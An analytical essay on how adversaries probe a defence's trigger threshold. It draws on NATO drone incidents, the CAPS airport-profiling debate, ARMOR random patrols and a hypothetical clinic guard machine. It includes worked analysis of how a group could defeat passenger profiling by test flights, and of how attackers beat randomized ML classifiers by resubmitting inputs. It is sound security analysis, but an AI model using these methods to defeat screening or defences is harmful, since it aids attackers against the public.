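The reports from that summer and autumn are detailed enough to time the defence's response. On 24 July, Romanian radar picked up the drone about 20 kilometres off the coast at 09:39, and an F-16 fired 83 minutes later, at 11:02, according to Newsbeast's Greek news report *F-16 κατέρριψε drone στη Ρουμανία*. Two days later, a pilot shot down a drone over the Black Sea five minutes after it entered Romanian airspace, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Romania hardt ut mot Russland etter ny nedskyting av drone*. On 16 August, a Spanish F-18 shot down a drone 17 minutes after it was detected, based on the times in a Turkish news-agency report, *Spanish F-18 shoots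 down suspected Russian drone over Romania* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026). On 17 October, two faster drones lasted about two and five minutes inside the border.

Some of these times are measured from the first radar detection and others from the border crossing, so they don't prove that the defence got quicker. The incidents do suggest that it shoots over empty land or sea. The drones of 24 July and 16 August fell on uninhabited land, and the others whose position the reports give came down over the sea. Romania's president said that the empty fields had allowed the pilot to fire. *O nouă incursiune rusească în spațiul aerian al NATO* (Ion, 2026) reports from agency dispatches that on 24 November 2026 Polish forces had authority to destroy a drone near the Ukrainian border, but let it go after it had turned back east, citing the danger to civilians.

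From this an observer could make a fair guess at the exception rule: the defenders fire when the wreck will fall on nobody, and tend to hold back when it might hit a house. He would not need a receiver or a drone of his own, because officials revealed most of the rule in their statements. The rule is humane, but it also shows intruders where they are safest. The clinic's machine would have the same weakness if it never used force near a bystander, because harassers would bring a pushchair to keep it from acting.

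Failed responses reveal different information. Euronews' *‘A restless and difficult night’ in the Baltics* (2026) reports that NATO jets twice tried to shoot down a drone over Lithuania in November 2026 and missed. Had the jets only followed the drone, an observer could not have told whether they were unwilling or unable to shoot it down. Because they fired, an observer could tell that they were willing and that this drone was hard to hit that night.

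The drones' later behaviour ought to show whether they were probing or straying. In September 2026 the air-power analyst Justin Bronk argued in RUSI's *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron* that a defence able to catch only propeller-driven drones would not last, because Moscow could send its probing flights at night, in bad weather or with jet engines. Less than a month later, the two drones of 17 October were suspected to be Geran-4s, a jet-powered type that Romania had never shot down before. Greet (2026), in *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Russian Drones Inside Romanian Airspace*, adds that the ministry published pictures of the engagement, including one of an F-16 firing a Sidewinder.

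This looks like a prober changing one variable after an unwelcome response. But Bronk also cites a Ukrainian estimate that Russia builds around 3,000 jet-powered attack drones a month. If more of the drones aimed at Ukraine have jet engines, more of those that stray will have them too. To tell deliberate probes from strays, one would have to compare the share of jet-powered drones over Romania with the share over the nearby Ukrainian ports on the same nights.

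The rising number of incursions is weak evidence for the same reason. EuroZprávy.cz's *Situace v Evropě se dramaticky vyostřila* reports a count that Frederic Lemieux, a professor, compiled from media reports, NATO statements and assessments by an American institute. He found 4 violations of NATO airspace attributed to Russia in 2022, 5 in 2023, 6 in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 25 in 2026 up to 20 November. Of the 25 cases in 2026, 20 occurred in Romania, where stray drones from the attacks on the Danube ports would be most common, so the trend may not show the sustained pressure on NATO that the article describes. The totals are also uncertain, because published counts can't all cover the same thing. For Romania alone, the Associated Press reported at least 19 drone entries by late July, the Kyiv Independent more than 40 in the first half of the year, and the Czech article 35 by the middle of October.

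Officials have often chosen words that fit both deliberate and accidental incursions. Dumitrescu (2026) reports in *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace* that NATO's ambassadors met on 12 August and held Russia fully responsible for the violations in Poland and Romania. A state that fires drones at a port next to the border is responsible for those that miss, whether or not it wanted them to. In November, when three Russian cruise missiles came down in Poland during a large attack on Ukraine, Tusk went further and called it a provocation. The missiles were certainly Russian, since Polish prosecutors identified them, but Tusk's claim about their purpose is still an inference.

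By then NATO was changing its own rule. An air-defence plan it agreed in July 2026 moves it from air policing towards active defence against drones and missiles, according to Antena 3's *„Suntem cam la limită*, which relays a Politico report. Poland also asked to shoot down drones and missiles over Ukraine before they reached NATO territory, but Rutte said there was no consensus for that. An adversary could conclude that NATO would still not fire on targets across its border.

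### Sightings over western Europe

In the east, it is usually clear where the drones came from, and the dispute is about intent. Farther west, nobody has proved who flew most of the reported drones, some of which may have been something else.

Edwards and colleagues collected 144 reported drone sightings between August 2024 and February 2026, excluding those that looked like hobby flights or spillover from the war. Nearly half were over military sites. The monthly average rose from 4 to 22.5 in the last four months of 2025. They judge it highly likely that the Kremlin ran a campaign, and likely that ships linked to Russia launched some of the drones.

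If that is right, the responses revealed a lot. In November 2025 guards on the ground at Volkel, a Dutch air base that reportedly stores American nuclear bombs, fired at up to ten drones, apparently without hitting any. In December two F-35s already in the air chased a drone away from the same base. Off Dublin, an Irish naval ship did not fire on four drones because its guns would have pointed at the coast. Jammers did not work around British air bases used by the Americans, and a police helicopter there gave up its pursuit over safety concerns. Germany changed its law so that the police may shoot drones down.

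The reported incident that most resembles a probe took place at Kleine-Brogel, a Belgian base. According to the defence minister, Theo Francken, small drones first tested the security services' radio frequencies. Larger drones followed, and the base's jammers failed because their operators had adapted. This matches the last row of the table, where an early flight helps a later one succeed. However, the account is the minister's, and nobody recovered an intact drone from any of the nuclear sites.

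The evidence against a drone campaign is substantial. The Dutch news outlets Trouw and Dronewatch examined 61 sightings from the autumn of 2025 and found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. Denmark closed Copenhagen airport for four hours that September and spoke of a professional actor. But in June 2026 its Defence Command concluded that its forces' sightings ranged from probable airliners to confirmed drones, and that they had no reliable baseline of normal drone activity for comparison. The rise in reports may partly reflect more people watching the sky after the first airports closed.

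Edwards and colleagues reply that Europe's radars could not reliably track small, low-flying drones, so most sightings would go unconfirmed even if they were genuine. That is a fair but limited answer. They go too far when they add that a high rate of false reports is, if anything, consistent with a Russian plan to create confusion. Such a rate is equally consistent with there being no campaign, so it is not evidence either way.

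The evidence from ships has a similar problem. The study maps tankers and freighters linked to Russia within range of many sightings, but such vessels pass through the North Sea and the Baltic constantly. When French officials detected five drones over the submarine base at Île Longue, the nearest ship on the map was just over 100 kilometres away. It would help to know how often a suspect ship was equally close on nights when nobody reported a drone. Edwards and colleagues describe the ship evidence as circumstantial. European governments have not publicly blamed Russia for these flights, with one exception. In February 2026, the Swedish military jammed a drone close to a French aircraft carrier near Malmö and traced it to a Russian intelligence ship.

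A few cases are better supported than the reports as a whole. Danish police confirmed up to 20 large drones over the port of Køge in January 2025, and the Malmö drone came from a known ship. These cases make it credible that somebody was examining military sites, but they are weaker evidence of whether that person wanted to learn when the defenders would shoot or just wanted photographs.

### Cold War flights along the Soviet border

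The purpose of an incursion is easiest to establish from the records of the side that sent it. During the Cold War, American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, partly to make the air defences react. These "ferret" missions, which Edwards and colleagues cite as a precedent for the drones, helped to identify radar sites, gaps in coverage, and how Soviet commanders sent up interceptors. American records that are now public leave little doubt that this was the intention.

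American reconnaissance flights during the Cold War show that a state will take serious risks to learn how another state's defences respond. Soviet fighters shot down several of the planes, and airmen died. Drones remove most of that risk. They carry no crew and can be built cheaply by the thousand, so the number a state can lose while probing depends mainly on money and on how the other side might retaliate.

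But the ferret flights are weaker evidence about how adversaries find a trigger threshold. Much of what they collected concerned how the Soviet Union detected and tracked aircraft, which a planner can use to get bombers past radar without knowing when a pilot would be ordered to fire. The clinic's harassers, by contrast, don't mind being seen as long as they know how far they can go.

### Setting off someone else's rule

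Staging an incident is harder than probing because the adversary must already know the threshold or guess it. In the Gleiwitz incident of August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station so that Hitler could claim that Poland had struck first. This is a poor match for the accomplices with the theatre knife, who want to make a sincere defender use force. Hitler's government knew the attack was staged, had already decided on war, and used the incident as an excuse.

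Events in 2025 and 2026 come closer to a staged incident, though the evidence of intent is thin. Russian jamming and false navigation signals have diverted Ukrainian attack drones bound for Russian ports and refineries into Finland and the Baltic states. On 19 May 2026 a Romanian F-16 shot one down over Estonia, so Russian electronic warfare had in effect triggered a NATO response against a friendly country's weapon.

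Russia jams Ukrainian drones to make them miss its refineries, and a drone that misses has to come down somewhere. The incident turns Ukraine's allies against Ukrainian drones and embarrasses everyone involved except Russia, without harming Russia, so it would be a model staged incident if Russia had planned it. Edwards and colleagues add that Russian-aligned networks online have blamed drone incidents elsewhere in Europe on Ukrainian provocation, so an audience for the story already exists. Showing that Russia intended the detour would require something like an order, or a pattern of false signals that steered drones towards Estonia when sending them into the sea would have protected the refineries equally well.

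The Estonian case also shows that good judgement may do little to help a defender. The pilot faced a real attack drone in the airspace he was there to protect. With better sensors he might have known that it was Ukrainian, but it could still have killed people where it fell. A guard machine would be in much the same position if it faced a frightened patient with a real knife whom someone else had pushed through the gate.

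## Whether probing helps the attacker: the dispute over airport screening

An adversary who probes a defence may learn that his plan would fail, and drop it. Researchers who study airport screening have argued since 2002 about whether probing helps attackers on balance, and both sides have used numbers to support their case.

The dispute began with the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system, or CAPS, which the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced at airline check-in counters in 1999. CAPS compared each passenger's history of ticket purchases with a secret profile of a terrorist and gave the passenger a threat index. Airport staff gave extra scrutiny to the passengers with the highest indices on each flight, reportedly between 3 and 8 per cent, and to a few others picked at random. The index resembles the clinic machine's threat score, but it was based on who passengers were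 rather than what they were doing at the time.

### Finding the member whom the profile misses

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued in *Carnival Booth*, a paper for a course at MIT, that a terrorist group could beat any system of this kind without learning what was in the profile. The group sends a member on a flight, unarmed and with no intention of doing harm. If the guards single him out, the group sends somebody else. It keeps trying members until it finds one whom the guards leave alone flight after flight, and that member carries out the attack.

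Probing works only if passengers can tell whether the system has selected them. Chakrabarti and Strauss thought selection was obvious to passengers, since it might mean questioning, a separate queue, a body search or an escort to the gate. They quote a Microsoft executive who realised his airline had marked him when guards kept unpacking his hand luggage on trip after trip.

The profile must also stay the same between the test flight and the attack. Chakrabarti and Strauss presumed that it did, because the Justice Department had to certify the profile and did so only occasionally. The group must be varied enough for the profile to miss at least one member, and they pointed to recent suspects as different as a young Californian who had fought for the Taliban and a British citizen with explosives in his shoes. Finally, test flights must carry no penalty. The police have no reason to arrest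 a passenger who has no weapon and no outstanding warrant, however high his index.

Chakrabarti and Strauss cite Newsweek reports that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 had earlier boarded the same flights they planned to seize, to make sure that they raised no suspicion. If the reports are right, a group will pay for harmless trips to test security, but this doesn't show that the group used the results to choose its members.

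### What probing costs the screeners

Chakrabarti and Strauss then compared CAPS with a system that picks people purely at random. In both, staff have time to search 8 per cent of passengers thoroughly, and everyone else gets only the basic check with a metal detector. They assumed that the thorough search catches 75 per cent of armed attackers and the basic check 25 per cent. Under random selection, the chance of catching an attacker is

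0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.29, or 29 per cent.

Under CAPS, they assumed, staff pick 2 per cent at random and the profile picks the other 6 per cent. If C is the chance that the profile flags the attacker, the chance of catching him is

0.75 × (0.02 + C) + 0.25 × (0.98 − C) = 0.26 + 0.5 × C.

CAPS does better than random selection if C is above 6 per cent. With unlimited probing, the group can find a member for whom C is zero, and the chance of catching him falls to 26 per cent. (The paper calls this four percentage points worse than random selection, but the difference between 29 and 26 is three.)

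The paper says it set the detection rates arbitrarily. Police Magazine reports that screeners at Los Angeles airport caught bomb materials and parts in 25 per cent of 70 covert tests, the same rate the paper assumes for the basic check, while those at Chicago's O'Hare caught 40 per cent in 75 tests. But the ranking of the two systems doesn't depend on these rates, as long as the thorough search is better than the basic one. The attacker prefers the system that is less likely to search him thoroughly, which after probing is CAPS, at 2 per cent against 8 per cent for the other system. The rates only affect how much his chance of being caught differs between the systems, which is 6 per cent of the difference between the two detection rates.

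The small gap of three points understates the effect of probing. If a profile picked out half of all attackers and nobody probed it, it would catch 51 per cent of them by the same formula. Probing lowers that figure by 25 points. So a fairly good profile is far better than chance against attackers who can't probe. Chakrabarti and Strauss accept that even a crude profile may flag many individual terrorists, but their claim is about groups, which need only one member to get through.

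Unlimited probing is impossible, so they also ran simulations to see how many flights a group would need. One unflagged flight isn't enough, because CAPS ranks passengers against the others on board, and someone just below the cutoff on one flight may be above it on the next. The simulations put 75 innocent passengers on each flight and drew scores from bell curves. The average scores were 50 for terrorists and 30 for everyone else in some runs, and 70 and 20 in others. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of settings and number of probes. If the group waited until a member had made four flights unflagged, CAPS did worse than random selection, and after six such flights the index didn't help at all.

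The more accurate profiles gave almost the same result as the mediocre ones, which Chakrabarti and Strauss found striking. But they counted only the probing flights of the member who finally attacked. A more accurate profile flags more candidates before one gets through, so the group would have to find more people and pay for more tickets.

A group can't test every part of the screening at so little risk. To find out whether the X-ray machine misses a bomb, somebody has to bring one, and if the machine detects it, the guards arrest him. Chakrabarti and Strauss therefore wanted to make the selection of passengers just as hard to observe. Staff could put flagged passengers' checked bags through a slower, more detailed scanner out of sight, or a guard could discreetly switch on an X-ray scanner built into the metal detector.

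The clinic's machine has a similar advantage over a man who plans to come with a gun, since walking up unarmed doesn't show him how the machine will respond to a gun. It has no such advantage over the harassers, because they can test exactly what they want to do, which is shout, follow people and stand in the doorway.

### The attacker who gives up

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, criticised both sides of the dispute over profiling. Supporters, they wrote, discuss how well profiling identifies terrorists but hardly mention whether the search that follows would find the weapon. Guards gave several of the September 11 hijackers extra scrutiny but let them all board, because nobody was looking for box cutters. Critics such as Chakrabarti and Strauss forget that a terrorist may call off an attack if a probe goes badly.

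Their example is a lone attacker who won't go ahead unless he has at least a 25 per cent chance of getting his weapon on board. The system has a 60 per cent chance of rating him as high risk, in which case he faces a thorough search that he has a 15 per cent chance of passing. Otherwise he faces only the basic check, which he has an 80 per cent chance of passing. He knows all these figures but not how the system rates him.

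If he doesn't probe, his chance of success is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.41. This is above 25 per cent, so he attacks. Now suppose he takes a harmless flight first. There is a 60 per cent chance that the guards search him thoroughly, in which case he realises that an attack would have only a 15 per cent chance of success and gives up. Otherwise he attacks with an 80 per cent chance of success, so his overall chance is 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. The nine-point difference is the chance that, without probing, he would have attacked as a high-risk passenger and succeeded.

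The result depends on how sure the attacker needs to be. Martonosi and Barnett calculate it only for 25 per cent, but the same arithmetic works for other percentages.

| Lowest chance of success he accepts | Successful attacks if he doesn't probe | Successful attacks if he does | Effect of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | 41% | 41% | None, since he attacks whatever he learns |
| Above 15%, up to 41% | 41% | 32% | Discourages him if the guards search him |
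| Above 41%, up to 80% | 0% | 32% | Encourages him if they don't |
| Above 80% | 0% | 0% | None, since he never attacks |

The cautious attacker in the third row would not attack if he couldn't first probe the screening with a test flight.

Nobody knows how sure of success terrorists need to be before they attack. Elsewhere in their paper, Martonosi and Barnett treat every minimum between 25 and 75 per cent as equally likely. They don't apply this range to the lone attacker, but doing so reverses the result of their example, and probing now helps him. Without a probe he attacks only if his minimum is 41 per cent or less, which has a probability of 0.32, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.32 × 0.41, or about 13 per cent. With a probe it is 32 per cent. They also suggest more realistic rates, in which the profile flags half of all terrorists, the basic check stops 20 per cent of those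 who undergo it and the thorough search stops 50 per cent. With these rates and the same range of minimums, probing barely changes the chance of a successful attack, which is 52 per cent without a probe and 52.5 per cent with one. The example proves that probing can sometimes prevent an attack, which is all they claim for it, but it gives a defender little reason to expect that.

The example also assumes that the attacker acts alone. If he has one accomplice, and the system rates the two independently, they can both take test flights and then send whichever one the guards ignore. The chance that at least one of them is rated low risk is 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent, which raises the chance of a successful attack to 51 per cent, compared with 41 per cent without probing. With a third member, the chance of success is 63 per cent.

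Martonosi and Barnett doubt that the two men's ratings are independent. Independence would mean, they say, that the intelligence services can't see connections between dangerous people. If the system always gave both men the same rating, the second man would add nothing, and the figure would stay at 32 per cent. The true figure presumably lies between 32 per cent and the figure for independent ratings, and depends on how well the group has hidden its connections.

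The example also depends on two other conditions. First, there is no random selection, so an attacker who is searched knows for certain that the profile flagged him. With random selection, he might put the search down to bad luck and fly again, although repeated flights would average out the luck. Second, the thorough search has to be much better than the basic one. If he would also get through the thorough search 80 per cent of the time, learning that he is on the list would not discourage him.

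### Checks that everyone goes through

Although they disagree about probing, the two papers recommend much the same thing. If random selection is rare enough to ignore, Martonosi and Barnett's model gives the chance of stopping an attacker as roughly

Q = p₁ + C × (p₂ − p₁),

where p₁ is the detection rate of the basic check, p₂ that of the thorough search, and C again the chance that the profile flags him. With their more realistic rates, Q is 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 35 per cent. An owner who wants to raise it to 40 per cent could improve the basic check by 5 points, assuming that the thorough search, which includes it, improves as much. To get the same gain from the extra steps of the thorough search alone, he would have to improve them by 10 points. From the profile alone, he would need about 17.

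The gain may be larger than five points, because some attackers will no longer think the attempt worthwhile. If attackers require a chance of success anywhere between 25 and 75 per cent, the overall chance of a successful attack falls from 52 to 42 per cent. Chakrabarti and Strauss get a similar result in their model. If the basic check caught 40 per cent of attackers instead of 25, random selection would catch 42.8 per cent instead of 29.

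Better basic checks also remain effective against probing. A group that has found a member whom the profile misses must still get him through the basic check, and test flights without a weapon don't help with that. But improving basic checks may cost far more per point of improvement, because they apply to every passenger. Martonosi and Barnett admit that nobody knows the key rates, and decline to call their result a policy recommendation.

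The clinic's equivalent of the basic check is any measure that protects people regardless of the threat score, such as a second locked door inside the entrance. An adversary who knows about the door still has to get through it.

### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Before 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport staffed one vehicle checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and followed a fixed sequence of roads. Anyone who watched for long enough could work out where it would be next. According to *LAX goes reliably random* (Jackson, 2008), James Butts, who was in charge of law enforcement at the city's airports, thought that terrorists watched for 18 to 36 months at a time. In August 2007 the police began to use ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California that chooses the times and places of checkpoints at random. They later used it for dog patrols too.

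ARMOR chooses patrol locations at random but favours those where more is at stake. Suppose one patrol covers two terminals. An attack on an unguarded terminal is worth 2 to the attacker at the large one and 1 at the small one, and an attack on a guarded terminal is worth nothing. If the patrol tosses a fair coin, the attacker chooses the large terminal and gains 1 on average. If the patrol goes to the large terminal two-thirds of the time, he averages only two-thirds at either. The designers assume that he knows these odds exactly, but even another year of watching wouldn't tell him where the patrol will be tomorrow.

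There is little evidence that this has worked. Butts told Jackson that by early 2008 the randomized checkpoints and patrols had found three firearms and three cars carrying drugs. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, in *Security Applications*, report that the police made more arrests after they adopted the program. But *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) points out that a larger budget also allowed the police to run several checkpoints a day instead of one. They would probably have found more even without the program. Taylor and colleagues list seven stops in January 2009 that turned up guns, and call the list encouraging but "not conclusive". A driver with a loaded pistol in the car is unlikely to have studied the checkpoints for 18 months, so these finds are little evidence of how the program affects adversaries who probe.

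The most important effect, deterring attacks, leaves no record. Taylor and colleagues consider switching such a system on and off to compare the results, but reject this as impractical at best and unethical at worst. They also report a laboratory game in which paid volunteers chose where to rob pirates guarding treasure. ARMOR's weighted lottery protected the treasure better than an unweighted one, whether the volunteers could observe the pirates' strategy perfectly, partly or not at all. However, the volunteers could observe without expense or risk. The game also compared two lotteries, so it doesn't show how much either improves on a fixed schedule.

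*AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) is the developers' own review of these projects. The airport police kept ARMOR for ten years after their own internal evaluations, which suggests that they valued it but doesn't measure its effect. A related system had a proper trial on the Los Angeles subway over 21 days in 2013, and its patrols caught significantly more fare dodgers than the usual ones. An earlier version had failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers' schedules.

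### People who don't mind being caught

Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, wrote *Fighting Terror with Uncertainty* within days of an attempt to blow up a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, when the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was praising its own "random unpredictable procedures". He argues that random checks ought to work on people like fare dodgers. Tax inspectors audit only a few returns and ticket inspectors check only a few passengers, but the penalties frighten many people they never check.

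A group willing to lose members has no such fear. The TSA hoped that terrorists would have to prepare for every check they might meet. Blaze argues that a group with enough volunteers should instead prepare several attackers for only the weakest screening. If the thorough search picks 8 per cent of passengers at random, the chance that it picks all three of three attackers is about 1 in 2,000. Any attacker who is not picked still has to pass the basic check, which the group has prepared for.

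Blaze adds that the group gains even if the guards catch someone. If a random search finds a bomb, the authorities must wonder who else got through unsearched, and they may have to ground every flight until they can search everyone. He concludes that any response to such a find would serve the terrorists.

That goes too far. A group that gets a day of cancelled flights has still lost a volunteer and a bomb, and Martonosi and Barnett cite a RAND study which found that terrorist groups greatly fear a humiliating failure. But Blaze is right that catching someone in a random check gives no reassurance about the next passenger, while catching someone in a check that everyone undergoes gives some. He too prefers universal checks, aimed at the few things that could bring down an aircraft. These checks needn't be perfect if they support each other, just as a safe that resists a burglar for 15 minutes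 is good enough if the alarm brings the police in 14.

His group belongs in the first row of the table, with the attackers who go ahead whatever they learn. It can use its volunteers for attacks instead of tests, so it hardly needs to probe, and a defence that makes probing harder would do little against it.

### What the prober would otherwise have done

The airport argument applies only partly to the clinic. An attacker whose probe crosses the machine's trigger threshold loses more than the few minutes a flagged passenger does. Below the threshold, though, probing is easier at the clinic than at the airport. The airport group needed many different members because the profile rated people, but one man can probe the clinic's machine by varying his behaviour, since that is what it rates.

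How a probe affects the danger depends on what the man would have done without it. Suppose he wants to force his way into the clinic but will try only if he thinks the machine probably won't stop him. If he already believes it won't, a test approach that meets force may deter him. If he believes it stops everyone, he would otherwise have stayed away, but a test approach that meets no response may persuade him to attack. The owner would want only a man of the first kind to probe, but can't tell which kind is at the gate.

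The harassers differ from both because they have options between attacking and giving up. If a probe meets force, they can come back the next day with slightly milder harassment. Martonosi and Barnett's attacker gives up because a thorough search leaves him no milder version of his plan.

The same responses have the opposite effect on someone who wants to provoke the machine. A rival who hopes to film it injuring a visitor may lose interest if it stays calm through three staged fights. If it uses force in the first one, he learns what kind of fight to stage again.

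## What a randomized trigger hides, and for how long

A rival who has provoked the machine with a staged fight can count on doing so again only if the machine treats the same scene the same way each time. The owner can prevent this with a randomized trigger, in which chance decides the threshold or the response to crossing it. This hides how much the machine will tolerate the next day, much as random patrols at Los Angeles airport hid where the police would be.

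The clinic's machine could draw its threshold on one of three schedules, each vulnerable to different attackers. It could draw a new threshold for every encounter. It could draw one on the day the owner installs it and keep it permanently, so that every clinic has its own. Or it could draw a new one at intervals, such as every Monday.

### A fresh threshold at every encounter

Suppose the owner gives up the fixed threshold of 70. For every encounter, the machine now draws a threshold from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of the thresholds fall between 50 and 70. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the machine always uses force when the score reaches the threshold. An approach with score s then meets force with probability

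P(s) = Φ((s − 60) / 10),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This gives 16 per cent at a score of 50, 50 per cent at 60, 84 per cent at 70 and 98 per cent at 80.

Halving no longer works, because a quiet answer at 50 tells the adversary nothing certain about the next encounter. But the curve itself stays the same, and he can estimate it by counting. If he makes n probes at scores near 60, about half of them meet force, and the share he observes has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Around the middle, the curve rises by about 4 percentage points for every point of the score. The standard error of his estimate of the mean is therefore about

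(0.5/√n) / 0.04 = 12.5/√n,

which is 2 points after 40 probes. Random errors in his score, which can ruin a halving search, do little harm here because they merely make the curve look a little wider.

About 20 of those 40 probes meet force, which is far more than most adversaries could bear. An adversary can reduce his losses by probing at a value of around 40, where only one approach in 44 meets force. The curve is flatter there, so he needs roughly 190 probes for the same precision, but only about four of them meet force. Either way, he has to assume he knows the shape and spread of the curve.

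Even a perfect estimate of the mean doesn't tell an intruder the next threshold. If his behaviour scores 40, he is safe under a fixed threshold of 60, but with a threshold redrawn each time he runs a 2.3 per cent risk per intrusion. Over 20 intrusions, the chance that he meets force at least once is 1 − 0.977²⁰, or about 37 per cent. To reduce that 20-intrusion risk to 2 per cent, he would have to keep his score below 30, which is about half the 59 points' worth of harm the harassers could do under the fixed threshold.

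Randomizing the threshold helps a real attacker, however. If his attack scores 70, a fixed threshold of 60 always stops him, but a threshold redrawn for each attempt stops him 84 per cent of the time. If he and his friends can make five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58 per cent.

The rival with the camera also gains. A scene that scores 50 would never set off a machine with a fixed threshold of 60, but it sets off the randomized one about one time in six. If he stages it ten times, he has an 82 per cent chance of getting his footage, and he doesn't need to map the trigger first.

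Harmless people also bear some of the risk. A courier who always runs to the door and scores 40 faces the same 37 per cent risk over 20 deliveries as the intruder, which raises the question of whether leaving this to chance is fair. The bell curve also has no lower limit, so even a visitor who scores 20 meets force about once in 32,000 visits. A clinic with a hundred such visitors a day would hurt one of them roughly every ten months. The owner could rule out thresholds below 50, but then harassers could also safely do anything that scores below 50.

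### Lucky once or lucky every time

The table compares the designs for two people who haven't mapped the threshold. The intruder comes five times a week for four weeks and scores 40 each time. The attacker's group makes five attempts within one week, each scoring 70.

| | Fresh threshold | Kept threshold | Weekly threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a patient prober can find | The average, never the next threshold | The threshold, in seven probes | The threshold, until Monday |
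| Chance that the intruder meets force at least once | 37% | 2% | 9% |
| Chance that at least one attack succeeds | 58% | 16% | 16% |

Frequent draws hurt the intruder, who has to be lucky every time, but help the attackers, who have to be lucky only once. An owner who fears both therefore can't choose a rate that is best against both.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that an attacker can beat a randomized image classifier by repeating the same attempt. They call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. Suppose a randomized classifier labels a picture correctly with probability p, and an attacker submits that picture N times. If the classifier uses fresh randomness each time, it is right every time with probability p^N, which shrinks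 towards zero as N grows unless p is exactly 1. If it draws its randomness once and keeps it, its answer never changes, so it is right every time with probability p. With p = 0.84 and N = 5, the two probabilities are 42 and 84 per cent. The attacker needs no skill, since he only resubmits the picture and looks at the label.

They tested this on randomized smoothing, a published defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. Fresh noise did worse than fixed noise at every vote size, including the 100 copies that the defence's inventors used, and it kept getting worse as the attacker made more attempts.

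Lucas and his co-authors also claim that randomness was never the reason such defences worked. To show this, they took three randomized defences, fixed the noise in each, and attacked both versions with full knowledge of the model. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once at least five copies voted. For the second defence, they found almost no difference. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with an image-generating model. It classified 88 per cent of the attacked pictures correctly with fresh noise, but only 67 per cent with the same noise every time. Alternating between two noise patterns raised this to 83 per cent, and cycling through three did as well as fresh noise.

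Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning. That is fair, but 21 points is a large loss, and it suggests that keeping a single random draw can weaken the defence considerably when the attacker has time to work against it. The recovery with three patterns is also less reassuring than it looks, because the attack came from a standard test suite, and someone who knew about the cycle could try to prepare a picture that beats all three.

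They advise avoiding randomness wherever possible, but only part of that advice applies to the clinic. They assume that a failed attempt takes little effort and is safe. At the gate, a failed attack is met with force, so a man on his own probably gets one try, with a 16 per cent chance of success under any of the designs. The 58 per cent chance applies to a group that can replace its losses, like the one Blaze imagined at the airport. They also accept that randomness helps against attackers who can only query a system and see its answers, which is all the man at the gate can do.

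### One kept threshold per clinic

A threshold that is drawn at random once and then kept is as easy to find by repeatedly halving the range as any other secret threshold. Random draws do help an owner with many clinics. Scharre worried that identical machines share their weaknesses, but if each machine draws its own threshold, a group attacking 50 clinics needs 50 searches instead of one.

However, a clinic with an unlucky threshold keeps it until the next draw. About one clinic in six will have a threshold above 70, and until then it will never stop an attack that scores 70. An attacker who doesn't care which clinic he hits can therefore try five clinics once each instead of one clinic five times, and his chance of succeeding at least once is again 58 per cent. Among 50 clinics, the highest threshold will typically be a little above 80 and the lowest a little below 40. The machine with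 the highest threshold will not respond to some serious assaults, and the one with the lowest may knock down the courier. A narrower spread would avoid both problems, but an outsider would then know more about every clinic's threshold before probing any of them.

### What a redraw is worth

How much redrawing a secret hinders an adversary depends on what a wrong guess reveals.

Suppose a secret has N equally likely values, and a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. If the owner never changes the secret, the adversary crosses off each wrong value. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere on his list, so he needs on average

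(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2

guesses. If the owner redraws the secret after every guess, crossing off values is pointless. Each guess then succeeds with probability 1/N, and he needs N guesses on average. Redrawing has multiplied his work by 2N/(N + 1), which is always less than 2. For a rule on ten facts with 1,024 combinations, of which exactly one permits force, the average rises from about 512 guesses to 1,024. (He does lose the certainty of ever finishing. After N guesses at a secret that keeps changing, he still has about a 37 per cent chance of never having hit it.)

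Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight reached the same factor of two for computer security in their 2011 book chapter, *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*. Operating systems place programs at random positions in memory, so an attacker who wants to hijack one has to guess where its parts are. The chapter cites an attack on a web server that took 216 seconds on average to find the right position among about 65,000. Redrawing the positions after every guess would have doubled the average time to about seven minutes.

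This limit doesn't apply to a threshold, because each wrong guess reveals whether the true value is higher or lower, and an adversary can combine those answers to keep halving the range. Redrawing the threshold after every probe prevents the search from ever closing in. That hinders the adversary by far more than a factor of two, but it makes the design a fresh threshold, with all its drawbacks. If the threshold were redrawn every three probes, the adversary could narrow it to a range of about 13 points out of 100 before each redraw.

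Evans and colleagues find that redrawing the threshold gives no protection against an attack that doesn't depend on the secret. At the clinic, harassment that scores 30 points is nearly always safe for the attacker, and a staged emergency that scores 90 nearly always works, whatever threshold the machine has drawn that week.

They think redraws are most promising where an attacker needs a long series of probes and a redraw makes him start again. In their example, a secret has four parts with 256 possible values each, and he finds the parts one after another. Without redraws, he needs at most 1,024 probes. If the defender redraws every 100 probes, he succeeds only if he completes all four searches between two redraws. On their assumptions, the chance of that is about 1 in 1,100, so he needs about 110,000 probes on average. They still call a redraw every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, because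 the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90 per cent. That is reasonable for a server that answers thousands of messages a minute, but at one approach a day, 110,000 probes would take about 300 years.
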